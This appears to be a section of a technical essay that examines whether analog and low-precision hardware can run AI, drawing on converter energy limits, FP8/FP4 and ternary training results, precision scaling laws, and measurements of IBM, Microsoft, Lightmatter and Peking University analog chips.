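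Experiments on recognising handwritten digits, an easy standard test, support these calculations. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) reports about 99% accuracy with 3.2 photons per multiplication and above 90% with 0.64. *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation* (2023) reports 98% with 0.038 photons, using a network trained with a model of the photon noise. These figures count only the energy of the light, so they are a poor guide to the electricity a complete optical computer would use.

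### Converters, mismatch and drift

AI systems store their data digitally, so an analog array usually needs converters at its inputs and outputs. The bound above applies to converters that sample a voltage on a capacitor. Lundberg found in 2002 that even the best fast converters used more than 100,000 times the minimum.

Boris Murmann, then at Stanford, fitted a formula to more recent converters in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (2021). A conversion with b effective bits takes about

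100 femtojoules × b + 1 attojoule × 4ᵇ,

where a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joule and an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸. A 4-bit conversion takes about 400 femtojoules, or 30,000 times the capacitor bound, so engineers still have a lot of room to improve it. At 10 bits the two terms are about equal. At 16 bits the second one dominates, and the total is only about 20 times the bound, so better engineering can't make high-precision converters much cheaper.

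A large array spreads this energy over many multiplications. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it needs 2,000 conversions for a million multiplications. Bowen, Regev and colleagues (2023), in *Analog, In-memory Compute Architectures for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that efficiency can rise without limit as arrays and problems grow. (Bowen works for Neurophos, an optical-chip company.) They acknowledge that the saving disappears if the network is too large for the array and the chip must load new weights for every input, because a million weights then need a million conversions. The saving returns if the chip uses each set of weights for many inputs.

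Their formula also assumes that a conversion takes the same energy in a large array as in a small one. Murmann's analysis shows why this assumption eventually fails as arrays grow. When N quadruples, the typical sum fills half as large a fraction of the converter's range, so the converter needs one more bit. Once noise is the limit, that bit quadruples the energy of the conversion, so sharing the conversion among four times as many products saves no energy per product.

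Manufacturing errors increase the energy needed. Capacitors smaller than a femtofarad can match to within about 1%, according to Murmann, and independent errors partly cancel in a long sum. Mismatch between transistors is a bigger problem. Lundberg reports that overcoming it in fast converters takes about 100 times the power that thermal noise alone requires, which is about the same increase that three more bits of precision would require.

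In arrays that store weights as resistances, it is also a significant problem to set the resistances accurately and read them consistently over a chip's lifetime, according to Murmann. Low resistances waste energy too. Half a volt across 10,000 ohms for 10 nanoseconds produces 250 femtojoules of heat per multiplication. Higher resistances waste less but tend to vary more between devices.

Shrinking transistors helps analog circuits less reliably than digital ones. Smaller transistors run at lower voltages, which reduces the energy of a digital signal, but an analog circuit at half the voltage needs four times the capacitance to keep the same precision. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020) finds that in one common design, which adds up charges, the maximum signal-to-noise ratio falls as transistors shrink.

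### The crossing point in modern CMOS

Murmann used his converter formula to estimate the energy of an analog array with 1,152 rows in a 28-nanometre CMOS process. His equations give the following energies for one multiplication and addition:

| Bits | Share of the converter | Capacitors and logic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 fJ | 2.7 fJ | 3.8 fJ |
| 6 | 5.1 fJ | 6.1 fJ | 11 fJ |
| 8 | 67 fJ | 11 fJ | 78 fJ |
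| 9 | 263 fJ | 14 fJ | 277 fJ |

Murmann estimates that a good digital design uses 150 to 200 femtojoules for 8-bit numbers, including its local memory. His analog total at 8 bits is lower, but it covers only the array and depends on his assumptions. He concludes that it will be hard for analog circuits to compete with digital ones above 6 or 7 bits.

Other estimates are similar. *A Review of SRAM-based Compute-in-Memory Circuits* (2024) considers analog circuits best at 3 to 8 bits, and digital circuits better above 10 bits and at 1 or 2 bits, where digital logic is very simple. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026) puts the practical limit for analog arrays at about 8 bits. Better converter design may shift these figures a little. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) bases a converter's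 precision on the accuracy of the computed result rather than of the converted signal, because removing even one unnecessary bit can save a lot of energy.

The energy part of claim 4 can therefore hold only for low-precision work, and the advantage may be modest even there. Murmann thought that analog designs in standard CMOS could have a five- to tenfold advantage over custom digital chips only if designers also solved how to move data and adapt to different networks. That advantage is far smaller than the roughly thousandfold theoretical saving that Rao's investors mention, though Murmann's comparison is with specialised digital chips, which use less energy than graphics processors. Murmann was more optimistic about dense resistive memories that could hold a whole network on one chip, where arrays might one day use about 0.1 femtojoules per operation.

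## Training experiments with fewer bits per number

Analog circuits save energy only at low precision, up to roughly 8 bits, so claim 2 of the argument conflicts with claim 4. If a lack of precision were limiting AI, analog hardware would make the problem worse. Engineers can test whether precision matters by training the same network on digital chips with more and fewer bits per number and comparing the results.

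Most of these experiments measure the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means p is typically about 13.5%. If rounding raises the loss by 1%, to 2.02, the typical p falls to about 13.3%.

### How low-bit training works

FP4 has only 15 values: 0 and, with either sign, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Most of a network's weights are so small that they would round to 0. Engineers therefore divide the numbers into blocks and store a shared scale factor for each block. In NVFP4, a format that NVIDIA describes in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the scale factor is about 0.005. Dividing by it turns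 0.03 into 6 and 0.011 into 2.2, which rounds to 2 and stands for 0.010.

MXFP4, a rival format, uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scale factors. In the same example, the scale factor would be 1/128, so 0.03 would become 3.84 and no number in the block would be stored as 6.

One unusually large number can make the others in its block round to 0, because it forces a large scale factor. The Hadamard transform spreads such a number over its neighbours. Its smallest version replaces a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so 8 and 0 become 5.7 and 5.7. When a program multiplies two lists of numbers pairwise and adds up the products, it can transform both lists first without changing the total.

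Stochastic rounding removes a different kind of error. Suppose a program has to round 1.6 five times, and the nearest FP4 values are 1.5 and 2:

- Rounding to the nearest value gives 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, which averages 1.5.
- Rounding up at random with a probability of 20% gives, for example, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 1.5, 1.5, which averages 1.6.

Stochastic rounding makes each result less accurate on average, but the errors cancel over many steps instead of adding up in one direction. NVIDIA's method uses it only for gradients, the numbers that determine how the training program adjusts each weight, because the extra error does more harm than good elsewhere.

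Long sums need more bits than the numbers that go into them. In FP8 with three binary digits after the point, the next value after 16 is 18. A program that adds up a thousand ones in this format gets stuck at 16, because 17 rounds back to 16. Chips therefore multiply short numbers but add the products in a longer format. According to *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), NVIDIA's FP8 circuits kept only 14 bits in these sums. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek worked around this by moving the partial sums into FP32 after every 128 products (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025).

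NVIDIA's FP4 method also keeps a master copy of all weights in FP32, so that rounding does not erase small adjustments.

"4-bit training" thus means that most of the multiplications have 4-bit inputs, while the sums and the master weights have 32 bits. An analog array adds its products as currents, and a converter reads the total with perhaps 8 bits, whereas a digital chip delivers it in FP32. A network that trains well with FP4 inputs on a digital chip might therefore not train well on an analog chip with equally coarse inputs.

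### From 16 bits to 8

BF16 was the standard format for training large models until recently. DeepSeek trained most of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model released in December 2024, in FP8. It kept the more sensitive parts at higher precision, including the output layer and the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another.

DeepSeek first compared the two formats on two earlier models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the losses differed by less than 0.25%, or less than 0.005 at a loss of 2. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that no open large model had used FP8 for training before.

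*To FP8 and Back Again* is more cautious about this success, arguing that DeepSeek would not have had to write its own low-level code if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough. The paper also argues that each new method needs thorough testing, because it may work only for familiar architectures and settings. Still, by September 2025 NVIDIA described FP8 training as widely adopted.

### From 8 bits to 4

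The longest 4-bit run that NVIDIA knew of at the time was its own. It trained a 12-billion-parameter language model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and an identical model in FP8. For most of the run, the loss of the NVFP4 model was less than 1% higher. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, when the training program makes smaller and smaller adjustments. Scores on standard tests differed little:

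| Type of test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Programming | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

NVIDIA suspects that noise in the tests explains part of the difference in programming scores. It evaluated both models in BF16, so the table shows the effect of training in FP4 but not of running the finished model in FP4. The baseline was trained in FP8, so the comparison leaves out any loss from switching from BF16 to FP8.

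Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, compared FP4 directly with BF16 and reduced the gap further. They trained one model with 8 billion parameters and another with about 32 billion, of which 3 billion are active for each token. After a trillion tokens, the loss with FP4 was less than 1.2% above the loss with BF16 for the first model and less than 0.81% above it for the second. Repeated runs of the same method differed by at most about 0.06%, so the gap is small but not explained by random variation between runs.

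When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in FP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15% of the layers in BF16 prevented this. NVIDIA had seen the same failure in 2025. This breakdown is the clearest sign in these experiments that a network can have too few bits, although only a small part of the network needed more.

Most of Agrusa's co-authors work at NVIDIA, which sells the chips that support NVFP4. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports similar gaps for models of up to 7 billion parameters. The gap was 0.94% with NVIDIA's 2025 method and 0.59% with a method that handles outliers better. Dropping stochastic rounding from the better method raised the gap to 0.66%, and dropping the Hadamard transform raised it to 0.73%. None of these experiments covers the largest commercial models, and Agrusa and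 colleagues say their conclusions may not extend to much larger runs or to models for images and sound.

One of NVIDIA's comparisons gives a rough idea of how much extra training data it takes to close a gap of this size. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens, its final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. To match the NVFP4 loss, about one percentage point lower, the MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens. NVIDIA's newest chips perform FP4 multiplications four to six times as fast as BF16 ones, so training in FP4 might still save time even with the extra data.

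### Three-valued weights

Some networks use even fewer bits for their weights. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), every weight in the main layers is −1, 0 or 1. The design is called BitNet b1.58 because a weight with three possible values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Multiplying by such a weight means adding a number, subtracting it or skipping it. Activations, the signals that pass between layers, still have 8 bits.

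With 3 billion parameters, BitNet b1.58 reached a perplexity of 9.91, compared with 10.04 for a conventional model of the same size. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. BitNet also averaged 50.2% on standard tests, compared with 49.7% for the conventional model, and used less than a third as much memory.

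*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model with 2 billion parameters that performs about as well as leading open models of similar size. This comparison is less controlled, because other developers trained those models on different data. Ma and colleagues trained their model with three-valued weights from the start. As in NVIDIA's method, a more precise master copy of the weights, here in BF16, collected the adjustments during training, and the finished model runs without it. The largest such model so far may be Maple, a reasoning model from the company DeepGrove that *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites. Its label, "20B-A1B", indicates 20 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active at a time. A controlled comparison with other models of that size would be more informative than the parameter count alone.

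### A formula for the value of a bit

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked for a general rule. They trained 465 small language models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, at precisions between 3 and 16 bits. They then checked the rule on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The loss L fits the formula

L = A/Nₑᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E, with Nₑ = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³,

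where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Rounding has the same effect as removing parameters, so a model with N parameters performs like a more precise one with only Nₑ. The cube appears because rounding affects the weights, the activations and the attention mechanism separately.

Kumar and colleagues assume that the cost of training is proportional to N × D × P. For a given amount of data, the cheapest precision is then the one with the lowest cost per effective parameter, whatever the budget. They found it at 7 to 8 bits, and warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. Both results correspond to a γ of about 4, which gives these values:

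| Bits | Effective share of the parameters | Cost per effective parameter (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 |
| 8 | 65% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.21 |

The prediction that training needs fewer than 16 bits per number has held, as the spread of FP8 shows. The law's general form has also remained useful. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), which studies weights with very few bits, uses it again, with an effective number of parameters that rises with the number of bits and then levels off.

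The table's predictions for 4 bits fit later results less well. It implies that NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 model should perform like an FP8 model with about 5 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with test scores nearly equal to those of the same model trained in FP8. But NVFP4 runs keep some layers and the attention mechanism at higher precision. Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to simpler integer formats and a fixed architecture, and they presented its trends as suggestive. Their runs were also short, and Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of FP4 methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first.

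BitNet uses 8-bit activations, so it shows only that the weights can have far fewer bits if the network is designed for it. This does not refute the warning about going below 4 bits, which concerned training with weights, activations and attention all at low precision.

The formula matters for claim 2 mainly because it levels off as bits are added. With γ at 4, going from 16 bits to infinitely many would help about as much as adding 6% more parameters. That figure is extrapolated from small models, but the direct comparisons between BF16, FP8 and FP4 are consistent with it. In these experiments, developers can trade precision for more parameters or more data, and current networks already have about as much precision as they can use.

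### Rounding a finished model

Kumar and colleagues also trained models in BF16 and rounded their weights afterwards. The damage from rounding grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. It also grows with the number of training tokens per parameter, perhaps because training on more data packs more information into each weight. Beyond some point, further training makes the rounded model worse, even though it still improves the unrounded model.

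This matters because developers often train small models on very large datasets to make them cheap to run. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, while about 20 would minimize the training compute needed to reach a given loss. Later rounding does less damage to models trained at low precision, because their weights have adapted to it.

### Arithmetic inside a network

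Rounding can also harm particular skills more than an average loss shows. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, studied arithmetic in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. They asked how large a transformer with a fixed number of layers must be to output the answer to a calculation on n-digit numbers. They compared transformers that use a fixed number of bits for each internal number with transformers in which that number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

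| Task | Fixed number of bits | Slowly growing number of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | Size grows at most with n² | Constant size |
| Adding many numbers | Size grows faster than any polynomial | Constant size |
| Multiplying two numbers | Size grows faster than any polynomial | Size grows at most with n² |

The difficulty is storing intermediate results. A column of 1,000 nines adds up to 9,000, which takes 14 bits, and the sum of a million nines takes 24. If each signal has a fixed number of bits, the sum of a long enough column won't fit in one signal, and the network has to spread it over many more. The required precision grows very slowly, and Feng and colleagues treat 32 bits as enough for inputs of about 100,000 tokens.

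They also trained small transformers from scratch in FP32 and BF16. Both versions added two numbers of up to 32 digits with more than 94% accuracy. On adding three binary numbers, the FP32 networks stayed nearly perfect, but the BF16 networks' accuracy fell sharply between 7 and 10 digits. The theorem probably does not explain this drop, because a column of three binary digits plus the carry never adds up to more than 5, which BF16 stores exactly. The coarser numbers may instead have made the method harder to learn.

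Rounding the weights of an already trained model, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, to 4 bits reduced its accuracy at adding three long numbers by nearly 20%. Additional training on arithmetic did not always fully restore its accuracy.

The theorem assumes that the network produces the answer immediately. A model that writes out its work can add the first two numbers, write down the total, add the third number to it and so on. Each step adds only two numbers, which a modest network with a fixed number of bits can do. The model can also pass the whole calculation to a program. A shortage of bits therefore limits what a model can calculate without intermediate steps or outside tools more than it limits what an AI system can calculate overall.

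### Reinforcement learning and the order of rounding

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by letting it attempt problems and making the tokens in successful attempts more probable. For speed, developers usually generate the attempts with one program and adjust the weights with another. Both programs use the same weights but round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to each token. If one program's probabilities are 0.1% higher for every token, its probability for a whole 1,000-token answer is 2.7 times as high. The training program then adjusts the weights using attempts that were generated with probabilities different from its own.

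Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to BF16. BF16 stores seven binary digits after the point, whereas FP16, an older 16-bit format, stores ten but covers a much smaller range of sizes. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters and selected 1,460 mathematics problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a good training method should reach nearly 100%. With BF16, a standard method peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another, then collapsed. The best BF16 method reached 95%, while a basic method with FP16 reached 99%. Larger models also trained more stably in FP16.

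Three more binary digits can therefore determine whether training succeeds. But FP16 has the same total number of bits as BF16, and the extra digits helped by making the two programs agree more closely. Qi and colleagues also ran a finished model at three precisions on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. It scored 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32, so more precise numbers alone did not make it better at mathematics.

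Rounding also explains why a language model can give different answers to the same question even when it always chooses the most probable token. The result of a rounded sum depends on the order in which the terms are added. If a program keeps three decimal digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

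In September 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines, an AI company, traced most of the variation in the order to the number of requests that a server handles together. The software splits up its sums differently for different numbers of requests. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, they explain that the number of requests changes unpredictably with demand, and that the same problem affects other types of processor. Many engineers had believed that the order varied because a chip's parallel circuits finish at unpredictable times.

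Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 distinct outputs in 1,000 identical runs. With software that always adds in the same order, all the outputs matched, but Morph puts the slowdown at about 34%.

Qi and colleagues object that making a model's answers repeatable is slow and does not directly remove the mismatch between the generating and training programs in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines, however, reported stable training once the two programs agreed exactly. Digital hardware can achieve exact agreement at any precision because its rounding follows fixed rules. An analog chip adds different noise in each run, so it could not achieve exact agreement without digital correction.

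### One stored number and a whole calculation

The number of bits in a stored value does not limit the precision of a calculation. A program can split a long number into pieces that fit the hardware, much as people multiply long numbers one digit at a time. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers. To square 1,414, it splits the number into 14 and 14, calculates 14 × 14 = 196, and combines copies of the result:

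1,960,000 + 2 × 19,600 + 196 = 1,999,396.

This shows that 1.414 squared is 1.999396, so 1.414 is slightly less than the square root of 2. With more pieces, the same machine can calculate any number of digits. A thousand decimal digits of the square root of 2 fit into 416 pieces of 8 bits each.

A program can also avoid rounding by storing the square root of 2 as a symbol with the rule that its square is 2. It can calculate (1 + √2)(3 + √2) = 5 + 4√2 using only small whole numbers. A language model with 4-bit weights can write such expressions as text or call a program that handles them, so the format of its weights does not limit the precision of its answers.

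None of these training experiments tests long simulations of chaotic systems, which are a harder case. Neural networks tolerate rounding partly because the errors in a long sum tend to cancel and because training adapts the weights to the errors that remain. In a chaotic system, errors grow instead. The doubling map, for example, loses one bit of precision at each step.

A network that learned to imitate such a system with 4-bit arithmetic might therefore fail much sooner than one would expect from its average loss. An AI system could still run a conventional simulation with as many bits as the task requires, but errors in the starting data would limit how far ahead it could predict.

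## Laboratory measurements of analog chips

Neural networks need about as many bits of precision as analog circuits can provide using little energy, so analog chips should be able to run them, and several laboratories have built chips that do. IBM measured a complete analog chip, which used about as much energy per operation as a good digital processor when run in its precise mode, and less than a third as much in its rough mode. Most claims of a hundredfold or greater energy saving are projections for larger or faster machines that nobody has built.

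### How a crossbar multiplies

A resistive crossbar is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a small resistive device at each crossing. Each device stores one weight as its conductance, and each row receives one input as a voltage. The devices multiply by Ohm's law and each column wire adds up their currents by Kirchhoff's current law, so the current at the end of a column is a complete sum of products. In this example, the conductances are in microsiemens (µS) and the currents in microamperes (µA):

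| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 µS, so 2 µA | 30 µS, so 6 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 20 µS, so 2 µA | 5 µS, so 0.5 µA |
| Current at the end of the column | 4 µA | 6.5 µA |

All columns work at the same time, so a grid of 256 × 256 devices performs 65,536 multiplications in one step. Engineers call this in-memory computing because the arithmetic happens in the memory that holds the weights, which saves the energy a digital chip uses to fetch them. A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent a weight as the difference between two conductances.

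Besides showing variation, drift and noise, the devices wear with repeated writing, as Ulmann and colleagues note. *Memristive Linear Algebra* (2024) reports that the best resistive cells have reached 1,024 distinguishable levels, or 10 bits, using several noise-reduction techniques, but working chips often use far fewer levels.

### IBM's phase-change chip

IBM's HERMES Project Chip stores its weights in phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline rather than glassy. *Kernel Approximation using Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) describes the layout. Each of the 64 cores contains a 256 × 256 crossbar, for a total of 4,194,304 weights. Each weight uses four phase-change devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones. A converter turns each 8-bit input into a voltage pulse whose length is proportional to the input, so the charge through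 a device is proportional to the input times the weight. Each core has 256 converters for its inputs and 256 for its outputs, which makes 32,768 on the whole chip.

The chip can read its products in a single phase or, for higher precision, in four. The table compares IBM's figures, from *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022), with the H100's rating without sparsity:

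| Chip and mode | Trillion operations per second | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, one phase | 63.1 | 0.10 pJ |
| IBM, four phases | 16.1 | 0.40 pJ |
| H100, FP8 | 1,980 | 0.35 pJ |

IBM's figures are for multiplications with 8-bit digital inputs and outputs, so they include the converters. The results are less accurate than the 8-bit format implies. *Mixed-Precision In-Memory Computing* (2017) compared an earlier IBM prototype with a digital multiplier, and 4 bits were enough to match the prototype's accuracy.

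The comparison is slightly uneven. IBM made its chip in an older process than the H100's, which puts it at a disadvantage. But the analog chip has the advantage of never fetching weights, which uses most of a digital chip's energy when it generates text for one user. However, a network small enough for the IBM chip takes up only about 4 megabytes at 8 bits per weight, so it would also fit in an H100's on-chip cache. According to the 2022 paper, analog chips will have to store weights more densely to compete strongly with digital ones.

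The chip reached 92.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test of sorting small photographs into ten categories. This was the best result until then for a multi-core analog chip with resistive memory. Much larger digital networks exceed 99%.

Smaller analog circuits can look far more efficient. *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* (2024) lists a 7-nanometre design that performs 351 trillion operations per second per watt, 36 times IBM's best figure. The design works with 4-bit numbers and holds 1,024 weights. It uses 2.8 femtojoules per operation, which is in line with Murmann's estimate for analog arrays at that precision.

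### Language models that tolerate noise

IBM has also adapted the networks to analog hardware. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary language models lose too much accuracy on such hardware to match even digital models with 4-bit weights. They therefore retrained models under analog conditions, with noise and coarse inputs, so that the weights would still work when slightly wrong. They report that, despite the noise, the retrained Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

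The noise was simulated, and even the smaller model, with over a billion weights, would fill more than 240 of IBM's chips. The baseline used 4-bit weights, a format that digital chips already handle efficiently. If analog hardware only matches that baseline's accuracy, it has to use less energy to be worth adopting. Büchel and colleagues also found that the retraining makes the models easier to run on low-precision digital chips.

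Other researchers have simulated larger models. In March 2026, *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* noted that earlier analog studies of large language models had stopped at 1 to 3 billion parameters. That October, Li, Wu and Chen included a Llama model with 8 billion in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*. They leave the original weights fixed on the analog arrays and train only a small set of additional weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights, the additions might be two 4,096 × 8 tables, which together hold 0.4% as many numbers. This improved the models' performance under several kinds of analog noise.

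The effect of analog errors also depends on the type of model. In most language models, a token corrupted by noise degrades every token generated after it. Diffusion language models instead fill in a whole passage over several rounds. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) finds that errors in the analog weights harm diffusion models less, and attributes this to the models choosing each token later, when more of the context is clear.

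### Computing with light

Ulmann and colleagues describe an "ADC wall", the point at which converting analog signals to digital ones takes more energy and chip area than the analog computation. One way to avoid this is to convert less often. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine that keeps its signals analog through many steps.

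The machine represents 16 numbers by the brightness of 16 tiny lamps. Their light passes through a panel, where each pixel lets through a fraction of the light set by a weight, and 16 detectors each add up the light that reaches them. Analog electronics then apply a simple nonlinear function and send the results back to the lamps. Each loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the machine repeats it until the numbers stop changing.

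This repetition makes the effect of earlier noise fade, although each trip adds new noise. For example, if each trip replaces s with 0.5s + 1, s approaches 2 from any starting value. If noise shifts s by 0.1, the shift shrinks to 0.05 after the next trip and 0.025 after the one after that.

Kalinin and colleagues' hardware holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision. They ran 16 separate networks on it in turn, for a total of 4,096 weights. Together, the networks correctly classified about 98% of handwritten digits and 89% of small pictures of clothing. A simple digital network with as many parameters got about 97% and 87%.

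Most of the network was digital, though. In the smaller version, a digital input layer with 12,544 weights reduced each picture to 16 numbers, and a digital output layer with 160 weights turned the optical part's result into an answer. The optical part used its 256 weights about nine times per picture, so it performed roughly 2,300 of the network's 15,000 multiplications. Even if it used no energy, the network would save only about 15% of its multiplication energy. The readout was also slow. The loop settled within 180 nanoseconds, but the experimenters sampled the result for 6,400 nanoseconds to reduce noise.

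Microsoft's figure of 500 trillion operations per second per watt is a projection for a machine with 100 million weights, about 400,000 times as many as the present machine has. It also assumes a loop that runs at 2 gigahertz, 40 times as fast as the present one.

The machine also solves optimisation problems, including one related to the image reconstruction in Boche and colleagues' theorems. The optical hardware reconstructed one line of a 32 × 32 pixel test image. For a whole brain scan, which involves more than 200,000 variables, Kalinin and colleagues used a "digital twin", a program that simulates the machine. On most of a set of hard benchmark problems, the twin was faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, in some cases by a factor of about 1,000. That speed comes from the algorithm, which evidently runs well on digital hardware.

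Lightmatter, an American company, built a processor with its optics on chips. In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, a 2025 paper in Nature, its engineers used the processor to run ResNet and BERT, well-known networks for images and text, with accuracy close to that of digital hardware. They measured 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format with shared scale factors, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 1.2 picojoules per operation, more than the 0.71 used by the H100, a digital chip, in FP16.

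### How 3-bit cells give 24-bit answers

A crossbar can also solve the equation Ax = b, finding the list x from the table A and the list b instead of multiplying A by x to find b. Sun, Pedretti and colleagues (2019), in *Solving matrix equations in one step with cross-point resistive arrays*, did this with feedback. Amplifiers adjust the voltages on the crossbar until the current the crossbar delivers to each row cancels the input current there. At that point Ax = b, and the voltages are the solution x. For example, with a single device of 3 microsiemens and an input of 2 microamperes, the voltage settles at ⅔ of a volt.

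The answer is only as accurate as the devices. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, improved it at Peking University with a method called iterative refinement. The circuit finds a rough solution, a second calculation determines how far Ax still is from b, and the circuit then solves for a correction. Suppose that the equation is 3x = 2 and that the circuit's answers are always 3% too low:

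| Round | Circuit's answer | Total so far | What is left of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6466667 | 0.6466667 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.0194 | 0.6660667 | 0.0018 |
| 3 | 0.000582 | 0.6666487 | 0.000054 |
| 4 | 0.00001746 | 0.6666661 | 0.00000162 |

Each round, the circuit works on a remainder 3% as large as the previous one, although its own accuracy does not improve. After five rounds the relative error is 0.03⁵, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, equivalent to 25 bits.

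Errors as small as 3% occur only for easy matrices. In one experiment, the rough solution was off by 18.6% on average, because small errors in the matrix had a large effect on the answer. Zuo and colleagues typically gained about 3 bits of precision per round, cutting the error to about an eighth each time. They reached 24 bits after nine rounds for a 4 × 4 matrix and after about ten for a 16 × 16 one. If the rough circuit is too inaccurate for a matrix, the rounds don't converge.

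The remainder has to be accurate, or the method fails. If the machine also calculated 3x and got a result 3% too low, the answer would settle at 0.687, which is 3% too high, and more rounds would not help. So most of the precision has to come from multiplying A and x.

Zuo and colleagues get high precision by splitting each number across several cells. Each cell has eight levels, enough to store 3 bits. They write a 12-bit number such as 2,037 as 3 × 512 + 7 × 64 + 6 × 8 + 5 and store 3, 7, 6 and 5 in four different cells. The number it is multiplied by enters the chip one bit at a time. Each crossbar then only has to produce a small whole number, and a converter rounds its output to the nearest one. In the 12-bit experiment, the chip performed 288 of these small multiplications, and all 1,152 results were exactly right.

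This is in effect digital computing, with rounding at every reading, and its energy use also grows like that of a digital multiplier. One 12-bit round takes 96 small multiplications, and the same scheme would take 384 at 24 bits, four times as many. Adding those 12 bits of precision to a single analog voltage would take about 17 million times the energy.

The slicing is a sensible response to noise. *RePAST* (2022), a proposal for a similar accelerator, had already concluded that analog circuits are too noisy to hold a 16-bit matrix in one piece. IBM used refinement in 2017, when a phase-change chip did the rough multiplications and a digital computer calculated the remainders, which gave solutions of any desired accuracy. The Peking machine does the accurate multiplication on a resistive chip as well. But a personal computer controlled the experiment, the equation-solving circuit was an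 8 × 8 array on a circuit board, and larger equations had to be split into blocks.

The machine did pass a realistic test, solving the matrix equation that a base station with many antennas uses to separate the signals of different phones. With 128 antennas and 8 senders, after three rounds it made no more errors than a digital processor using 32-bit numbers.

### The factorisation chip and the AX100

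The same group at Peking University published a chip for matrix factorisation in Nature Communications in January 2026. Factorisation compresses a large table into two smaller ones. If 1,000 people rate 500 films, the table has 500,000 entries. Describing each person and each film by ten numbers takes 15,000 numbers. Multiplying a person's numbers by a film's predicts the rating. To find these numbers, the chip holds the films' numbers fixed and solves for the people's, then does the reverse, and repeats. The crossbar solves each of these subproblems in one step.

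According to flash.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek news report, the team tested the chip on recommendation datasets as large as those Netflix and Yahoo use. In a second test, compressed images looked almost the same as those produced with full-precision digital computing and needed half the storage. Both tasks tolerate small errors, which suits analog hardware.

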